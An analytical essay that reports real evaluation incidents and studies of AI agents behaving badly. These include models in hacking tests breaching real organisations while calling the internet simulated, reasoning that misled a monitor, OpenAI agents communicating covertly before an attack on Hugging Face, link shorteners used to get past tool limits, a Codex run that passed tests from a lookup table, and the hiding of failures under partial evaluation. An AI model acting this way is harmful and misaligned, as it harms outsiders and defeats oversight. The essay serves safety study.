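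Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report that 10 of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well but did not oscillate steadily. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. The radio signals were stable enough over the 2 milliseconds of each measurement to earn a good score.

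Neither the tracks nor the switches were supposed to sense anything. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. One oscillator stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These circuits mostly gained a new input, so the experiment is closer to an example of an unlisted sense than of an unlisted action. It is still relevant to actions because a part that lets something in may also let something out, and because it suggests a limit to testing in simulation. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, since a programmer has to specify in advance which features of the surroundings can affect the device. For example, a simulated version of the oscilloscope circuit worked once the researchers represented the oscilloscope as a resistance,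 but they first had to know that it played a role. A sandbox for software agents has the same weakness if it contains only the connections its designers thought of.

### Agents that were meant to be alone

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another over about five days, using a shared internal service. The agents had legitimate access to the service for another purpose, and its makers had not designed it to keep users apart. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

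A list of each agent's tools would have included the service but not the other agents. Together, the agents also achieved things that METR says they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An accurate map of one isolated agent would therefore have understated what the group could do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with help from Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 complete records of agents' runs. The totals are approximate because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and because their data did not capture all the communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* confirms the main finding that the company's models, running with reduced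 safeguards, used unauthorised channels to communicate.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. By then the agents' ability to communicate was known, and anyone mapping what they could affect would have had reason to add it and reconsider the task.

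Unlike the evolved circuit, which had no understanding of radios, the agents could read, reason and recognise that others were present. But in both cases, a component that people had supplied for one purpose also carried something else. Describing a component by its purpose will not reveal this, so it helps more to ask who else uses it and what passes through it.

### Building the limits in

If no list is likely to be complete, a designer can try to restrict what reaches the agent. Bentley and colleagues built such a system around one shared document, a fictional secret report on a pandemic. For each of five audiences, including government leaders, medical staff and the general public, one agent reads the full report and writes a version that follows a policy for that audience. A second agent works only with that version and can request changes to the report, but the first agent decides whether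 to make them.

In the first of two tasks, the researchers tried to trick the public's agent into revealing that the disease killed everyone who caught it. For comparison, they built a second system with AutoGen, a widely used framework. Its agents shared a group chat, and their instructions were the only safeguard against revealing secrets. Both systems used GPT-4o, and the researchers repeated each experiment 30 times.

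| Deceptive prompt | Leaks with a shared chat | Leaks with restricted views |
|---|---|---|
| A request to tell medical staff the death rate | 37% | 0% |
| A false statement that the figure was no longer secret | 63% | 0% |
| A false statement that the policy now allowed disclosure | 83% | 0% |

In the second task, medical staff asked to have the report's longest incubation period changed from 7 days to 10. The restricted system updated the report and every version that was supposed to include the figure, and refused the same request from the public. The AutoGen agents also refused the public, but they handled the medical request inconsistently, and in one case the public's agent disclosed the new figure.

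Thirty trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10 per cent. A stronger reason to trust the result is that the agent did not have the figure and so could not reveal it. But this also makes the comparison one-sided, because the other agent did know the secret. Bentley and colleagues do not claim that AutoGen is inherently insecure, and they say developers could use it to build a system like theirs. They tested one document, one secret, three prompts and one default configuration.

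The restricted system still relies on a language model to protect the secret, because a model reads the whole report and writes the public version. If that model included the death rate, the public's agent could pass it on. Requests for changes also go back to a model with full access, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that hidden instructions in such text remain a risk. The agents in the test could only handle text, but if the public's agent had a command line on the same computer, it might open the original report.

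Restricting an agent's view also limits the goals it can carry out. The public version called vaccination a priority, but according to the full report, the disease resisted every existing vaccine. An agent that sees only the public version cannot reveal the secret, but it also cannot follow an instruction to warn people if they are in danger.

Another approach restricts where information can go rather than what the agent can see. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. Each step may be permitted even though the result is a leak. The system labels every piece of data with the places it may go. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both could, so the summary is subject to the same restrictions as the document. The system works only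 if the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the data passes through the software that enforces the rule. It would not restrict messages that agents exchange through a service the software doesn't monitor.

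## What happens when an agent is told the wrong thing about its situation?

An agent's prompt usually contains statements about its surroundings, such as which folder it is in or which systems it can reach. The agent may act on these statements for hours before anything contradicts them. In 2026 Anthropic found seven runs of its security tests in which Claude models were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

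The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which AI companies use to measure how well a model can hack before they release it. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environments were open to the internet, and neither company noticed. The prompts did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise or where the model was allowed to look. Anthropic also ran the tests without the filters that block hacking in its released products, to measure what the models could do.

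Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. In August the company found a fourth in records that its first search had missed. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers the fourth incident and examines the other three much more closely than the July report did. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

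| Model | What its reasoning took the outside systems to be | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | parts of a simulated internet | published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and opened a security company's database | time ran out |
| Internal research model | a sealed copy of the internet, with machines meant for other contestants | broke into one company's system | it recognised a real company and stopped |
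| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | a real company that was part of the exercise | downloaded user records and deleted an account | the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | machines set up for the exercise | took over an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | it used up its tokens |

PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely scan new software.

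Three of the four models had got stuck on the intended task before they turned to real organisations. Opus 4.7 had taken more than 1,800 actions against its fictional target when it came across a real company with nearly the same name. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 cut off its target by mistake, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it. The command for doing so failed because of a fault in the harness, and the model tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Its listed action space therefore differed from its effective one, since it included a command that did not work and left out the internet, which the model could reach.

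### Belief or excuse

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as people intend). The models had read that they were in a simulation, so they mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, arguably with good reason. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing company website does not prove that the internet is real. If this account is right, the false statement caused most of the harm, and a true one would have prevented it. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped without prompting.

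A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The September assessment is mainly about these two faults. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first account, writing that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when it was relying only on what Claude had said.

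When PyPI's registration page showed signs of being genuine, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before each action) that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay. It then decided that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that somebody had staged the scene. When security firms' scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors.

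A passage like this may express a belief that guides the model's actions, or it may justify something the model would do anyway, in the same words. Researchers can test whether the belief guides the model's actions by presenting evidence against it. If it does, the model should behave differently once that evidence is strong enough.

### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

Anthropic's researchers took the record of a run up to a chosen action, changed something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the results of the tool calls. A language model then judged whether the harmful action had occurred.

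For Mythos 5, they started reruns from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They added details typical of real systems to some reruns and details typical of a simulation to others. At action 67, the signs of a real system made the model's reasoning much more likely to mention that the target might be real (88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11), but its behaviour hardly changed. Whichever details it saw, it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns from action 67 and in 74 to 89 per cent from action 58. In one rerun it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

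The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In reruns with that line, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Von Frisch used the same logic when he turned the polarising sheet above his dancing bees, changed nothing else and saw the dances turn with it. When behaviour does not follow a cue, a biologist has to ask whether the animal noticed the cue and whether anything could have changed its behaviour in that test. Mythos 5 wrote about the signs of a real system, so it had noticed them, and its response to the outright statement shows that its behaviour could change. It therefore noticed the signs but did not act on them when it was less than certain.

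Unlike biologists, Anthropic's researchers can return the same subject to the same moment as often as they like, with no memory carried over from earlier trials. However, each rerun starts from a record in which the model has already begun to go wrong, and it may continue partly for that reason. The made-up tool results may also differ from what a real system would return.

Opus 4.7 had recognised from the start that it was attacking a real company. The researchers therefore compared evidence that the company was real with evidence that the attack was not allowed:

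| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Because the exercise network could reach the company and the names matched, the agent wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75 per cent of cases. When they asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had no permission. It could evidently work this out, but it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

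The research model's decision to stop looks less encouraging when tested the same way. Rerun from the point where it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5 per cent of reruns. That fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and rose to 100 per cent when they began the model's reasoning for it with a statement that the company was real. This model's belief did affect whether it stopped, but the belief had to be explicit, and the model probably stopped in the original run by luck.

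It helped more when the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model then gave up within four turns in every rerun that started from the point where its target disappeared. When the reruns started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of them.

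### Asking the model, and copies of it

The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from Mythos 5's run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be probably real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent. For the period when the research model was testing its surroundings, the corresponding figures were 66 per cent for fresh copies and 31 per cent for the original.

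This comparison is less clean than it looks. The copies were asked a direct question, while the original was busy with something else. Unlike the copies, the original had also read that there was no internet access, and anyone who hears this from a usually reliable source is right to need more evidence before believing otherwise.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and that each new observation is twice as likely if the internet is real. After one observation the odds are still 99 to 2, so it is reasonable for a model to call the website simulated. After seven independent observations, the odds are 128 to 99 that the internet is real. Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, though many of its observations were not independent, and a good replica would have produced some of them too. Still, the false statement can explain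 why Mythos 5 discounted any one clue much better than it can explain why Mythos 5 kept discounting clues until the end of the run.

The model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as the clues accumulated. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked it about this. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of answers. By action 250, the figure was about 15 per cent. It fell almost to zero after the harness replaced the earlier part of the prompt with a summary, and it stayed there while the model published the package. After a second summary, it rose to about 40 per cent. Nothing in the outside world explains that rise, so the answers must have depended partly on what the summaries kept.

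The answers also depended on the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the admission and declared the environment certainly simulated, and in 7 per cent it stopped or did less. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this "a lazy hedge" when challenged and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. Because the wording of a question changed the answers so much, none of these percentages measures what the model believed. The contradictions are better evidence, since two incompatible answers cannot both be honest reports of the same belief.

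To avoid relying on the model's own words, Anthropic used tools that interpret its internal activity. One of them turns this activity into a paragraph of ordinary text. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of those the tool's text indicated that it was real. For example, Mythos 5 called one payment page simulated, but the tool's text described a genuine one. Another tool found words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in comparable passages.

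Anthropic treats these readings as weak evidence. The text-producing tool can produce false statements, and the other tool produces only single words. Some of the most suggestive phrases also have an innocent explanation. If a model is writing an argument that its surroundings are simulated, "building a justification for continuing" may simply be an accurate description of that argument. The evidence-editing experiments are more persuasive because they don't depend on what the model reports about itself.

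Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor, another Claude model that Anthropic used to check the records of the runs for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. An evaluator that relies on an agent's account of its situation can adopt the agent's mistakes.

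### Repeating the exercise in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, the model received a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another set of tasks, the model did ordinary software work that it could complete only by testing or crossing the sandbox boundary.

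| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic compares Mythos 5's 82 per cent with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and both newer models did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on the capture-the-flag task. The trend towards better behaviour is much clearer on the sandbox tasks.

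The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the program that ran the exercises was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right to suspect a test. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated something as fake in its reasoning. In 76 per cent of these runs it thought the whole environment was fake, and in the rest it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real can still do harm, because it can be mistaken, as Mythos 5 was when it thought this on the real internet.

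Anthropic found no single cause. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one, and in training it would usually be right. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks with a legitimate obstacle that rewarded only accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of alignment tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

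### When the connection was deliberate

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave several models a hacking challenge and deliberately left internet access on. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

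The institute's researchers then repeated the evaluation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the behaviour was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

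This is the strongest evidence against blaming the July incidents on a mistaken belief, because the model could state the correct answer and still attack. It is weaker evidence against stating a scope. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, so its original evaluation doesn't show how they would have responded to a clear limit.

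The institute's study also matters because most of the other evidence comes from the company that made the model. METR agreed in September to investigate the four Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to records and staff, but it does not appear to have published its findings. METR's October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is a separate and lighter review based only on the company's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions. METR's access has since grown. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as employees do.

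Milder cases have come from everyday websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and their effects minimal.

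The link-shortening case is a small example of an effective action space that exceeds the listed one, since a shortened link let Claude fetch more than the tool's limits were supposed to allow. The form shows what can happen when an agent treats a real website as material for a task. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes a homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department, in which it falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

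### Would a correct map have been enough?

If the people running the exercises had drawn a correct map and acted on it, they would probably have prevented the four incidents. They would have found the open connection and closed it, and Anthropic believes nothing would have happened after that. Isolation can also fail, as it did with OpenAI's agents, but the models in these four incidents didn't have to break out of anything.

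Giving the models a correct account of their situation would have helped some more than others. Opus 4.7 stopped when it learned that it had no permission. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 mainly needed a way to give up. The benefit is less clear for Mythos 5. In July Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The later simulations cast doubt on this, at least for Mythos 5, because the task had a stated scope and the model still did severe harm in 82 per cent of runs. That figure is hard to apply to the original exercise, though, because the simulations included provocation and the model correctly suspected that it was in a simulation.

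A limit's position in the prompt also affects whether the model follows it. In other reruns, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read before acting, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. This fell to 55 per cent with one turn in between and to 40 per cent with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The model was already on the wrong course in these reruns, and a limit stated at the outset might have kept it from starting. But over a run of 1,900 actions, an instruction given at the start could lose its effect as the model's own activity accumulates.

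Anthropic now asks outside testers to put limits in the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access". It also asks them to confirm beforehand that the task can be solved. If somebody has left the connection open, a model that trusts the claim has a reason to conclude that any website it reaches must be fake, whereas the instruction gives it a reason to leave the website alone, whether it is fake or not.

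## How does a goal come to reward the wrong thing?

Anthropic's test prompts gave the models a false picture of their surroundings. A goal can also fail when every statement in the prompt is true. The reward may depend on a cue that the agent can produce without doing the task, or the person who judges the work may see less of it than the agent does. Biologists have long studied the first of these problems because buildings and litter keep causing it.

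### Beer bottles and solar panels

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base, much like a female's wing covers. A male could rely on those features to find a mate as long as nothing else in the bush shared them.

Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they recognise by its polarised reflection. Asphalt and solar panels polarise light in a similar way, so mayflies lay eggs on them too, and the eggs die. *Exploiting common senses* (Elmer, Madliger and colleagues, 2021), a review of how knowledge of animal senses can help conservation, calls such cases sensory traps and describes some repairs. Fewer aquatic insects came to solar panels after researchers divided the panels' active area into smaller pieces. On Florida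 beaches, where lamps had been leading newly hatched turtles away from the sea, dimmer amber lights reduced the problem. In both cases people left the animal's cue alone and changed the surroundings so that it misled fewer animals. The designer of an AI agent can also change the surroundings, or can choose a different cue.

Biologists divide the ways human activity disturbs animals' perception into masking, distracting and misleading. Elmer and colleagues give examples that fit each. Noise from gas compressors masks the calls of ovenbirds, which then mate less successfully. Motorboat noise distracts hermit crabs, so people can get closer before the crabs withdraw into their shells. Plastic in the sea misleads seabirds into eating it, because it gives off a chemical that their prey also releases.

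The division also applies to software agents, though this is an inference. A harness masks an error message when it cuts the message out of a long log, and pages of irrelevant code can distract a weak model from the button it needs. In these cases the goal may be good, but the agent fails to reach it. A misleading cue is worse for someone writing a goal, because the agent succeeds by the stated measure and has no reason to look further.

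### Thirty programs, each with two sets of tests

For a programming agent, passing the tests is a cue that the program works. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap between passing and working can be. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads a common data format to an entire operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A second, hidden set tested the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test combined all three in a single query. The specification required such combinations, so a program that followed it would pass both sets.

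The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The researchers then measured the gap between the share of visible tests and the share of hidden tests that the agents passed. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000, although size alone predicted the gap poorly. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

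In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The resulting program looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected attempts by their visible score, so it kept the table.

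Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts could not pass information to one another. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues also call this reward hacking, the usual name for earning a reward without doing what the reward stands for, although they say the agent did not do it on purpose. The label seems too broad, because the hidden tests are harder and an honest programmer who made a mistake in a difficult program would also pass a smaller share of them.

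A further experiment helps separate the two explanations. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, which gave the agents a better cue. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do that work but had lacked a reason to. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the feature combinations in these tasks were hard to build. If so, the agents lacked the skill, and a better cue would not help.

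The database also shows why mapping what the agent can perceive isn't enough. An agent that can write and run its own query could have discovered that its program failed on combined features, so by Ay and Löhr's definition the difference was part of its world, but the score didn't reflect it. Somebody also has to list what the reward responds to and compare that list with what the agent can detect and what the user wants.

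A faulty cue can do more damage in training, where it may leave a lasting habit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use training tasks had mistakenly rewarded guessing login details. A reward for getting into an account is presumably the same whether the agent guessed the password or got it from the user. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training set. Anthropic checked every environment in its computer-use training and removed the faulty ones from future runs. Even so, it found that Mythos 5.1's rate of successful cheating in training environments was at or near the lowest of any recent model.

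### Nobody wrote the mayfly's goal

A goal can be misspecified only if someone set it and meant something else. In the coding task, a person wanted a compiler. That person can look at the table of stored answers and say that this is not what they meant, and somebody could have asked them beforehand which programs the compiler had to handle. Evolution has no author, and nobody wrote a rule telling mayflies to lay eggs where light is polarised. A mayfly on a solar panel has therefore made a mistake only in the sense that it will leave fewer offspring.

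Selection also acts on the two errors in opposite directions. Eggs laid on a solar panel produce no mayflies, so natural selection works, however slowly, against insects that choose panels. In SpecBench, selection between attempts favoured the table of stored answers because it scored best. More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The animals' traps appeared when people changed surroundings in which an old cue had worked well, but a reward can fail even in the surroundings it was designed for, because training searches for whatever earns the most, including outcomes the designer never considered.

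### An evaluator who sees only the log

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare pairs of short video clips and choose the better one. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping in the flat image. The researchers then added lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

They were using an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of results, a program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the agent then trains to score well with the reward model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mention the robot hand as a brief early sighting of a problem that they analyse mathematically. In their model the agent sees the full state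 of its environment, but the evaluator sees only part of it, for example a log of what the agent's commands printed. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges accordingly:

V(log) = Σ B(s | log) · G(s)

Here s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its true value to the evaluator, and B(s | log) is the probability that the evaluator gives it after reading the log. V is therefore the log's apparent value. When two logs have apparent values V₁ and V₂, the evaluator prefers the first with probability

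P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

where a larger β means more consistent choices. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. It therefore learns the apparent values and trains the agent to maximise them.

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. It can stop after the drivers, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install CUDA while discarding any error messages. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation. The drivers alone are worth 1 to the user, and both packages together are worth 11. If CUDA fails to install, the total is −4 when the error is in the log and −5 when it is hidden. The −5 includes the penalty for hiding that the researchers used in their experiments.

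Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks the two explanations of a short log are equally likely. The short log then appears to be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. In a harder case, CUDA installs successfully one time in ten, and a suspicious evaluator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure, so the short log appears to be worth −4.4. The table gives the average value of each plan.

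| What the agent does | True value, CUDA works 1 time in 2 | Apparent value | True value, CUDA works 1 time in 10 | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

Suppose CUDA works half the time. The user is best off if the agent tries it and logs any errors. But the agent looks better to an evaluator if it discards the errors, because the evaluator thinks a short log may mean that the agent stopped. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its failures, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The evaluator could prevent this only by attributing more than five out of six short logs to hidden failures.

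That much suspicion does harm when CUDA installations rarely succeed. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator would take the short log as a sign that the agent hid an error. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, and to log the failure to prove it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. More trust would not help, because attempting the installation and discarding any errors always looks better here than stopping. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, and a success looks excellent.

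Overjustification can also lead an agent to produce reports the user doesn't want. In another example the agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, which prints nothing when it installs successfully unless the agent switches on a long report. If the installation works half the time and the report takes 1 point off the user's score, an evaluator who thinks that more than 30 per cent of silent logs mean success will teach the agent to skip NumPy, because it gets credit anyway, while one who thinks that fewer do will teach it to print the report. Whatever the evaluator believes about silent logs, the agent never learns to install NumPy without the report, which is what the user wants.

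Lang and colleagues also ran the training with a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the calculation predicted, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four of the settings they tried.

### Why one of the two errors must appear

The theorem behind these examples rests on simple bookkeeping. Let J be the true average value of the agent's plan and J_obs its apparent average value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. Then

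J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training selects a plan that looks better than the truly best plan, so its true value J is lower but its apparent value J_obs is higher. This is possible only if overestimation (E⁺) rises, underestimation (E⁻) falls, or both, by enough to outweigh the lost true value. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when overestimation and apparent value both rise, and overjustification when underestimation and true value both fall. When the agent hides CUDA errors, true value falls by 0.5 points but overestimation rises by 1.5. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents whose evaluators lack the time to read a full record.

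The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the evaluator chooses according to the formula above, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the plan with the highest apparent value. People are less consistent than the formula, but Lang and colleagues expect that this inconsistency won't improve the outcome. The theorem does not predict how often training will go wrong or how much value the user will lose. Training can also go right, as it does in the first CUDA case if the evaluator is suspicious enough. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator's estimate, and the agent need not intend anything or even represent the evaluator.

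This model also assumes that observations come from the environment and never directly from the agent. That is harder to accept for language models, because a real agent usually ends its work by telling the user how it went. Reading more text from the agent can then make an evaluator less accurate, as happened to the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning in Anthropic's security tests.

Lang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024 with detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge in real training when evaluators see only part of the work or have little time. Their own experiments use only a few states and a simulated person, so they show that the mechanism works as described but not how common it is.

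### Working back from what the evaluator saw

If the developers know what the evaluator saw and how the evaluator interprets it, they can sometimes recover the true values. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 90 per cent chance of meaning that both packages were installed and a 10 per cent chance of meaning that only Python was. Both packages are worth 6 and Python alone is worth 1, so a silent log appears to be worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. A system that learns from the evaluator's comparisons finds only the 5.5 for silent logs. But other logs have a single explanation, so the system can compare failed attempts with and without Python to work out that Python alone is worth 1. It can then solve 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, where x is the value of both packages, and find that x is 6. An agent trained on the corrected values installs NumPy quietly.

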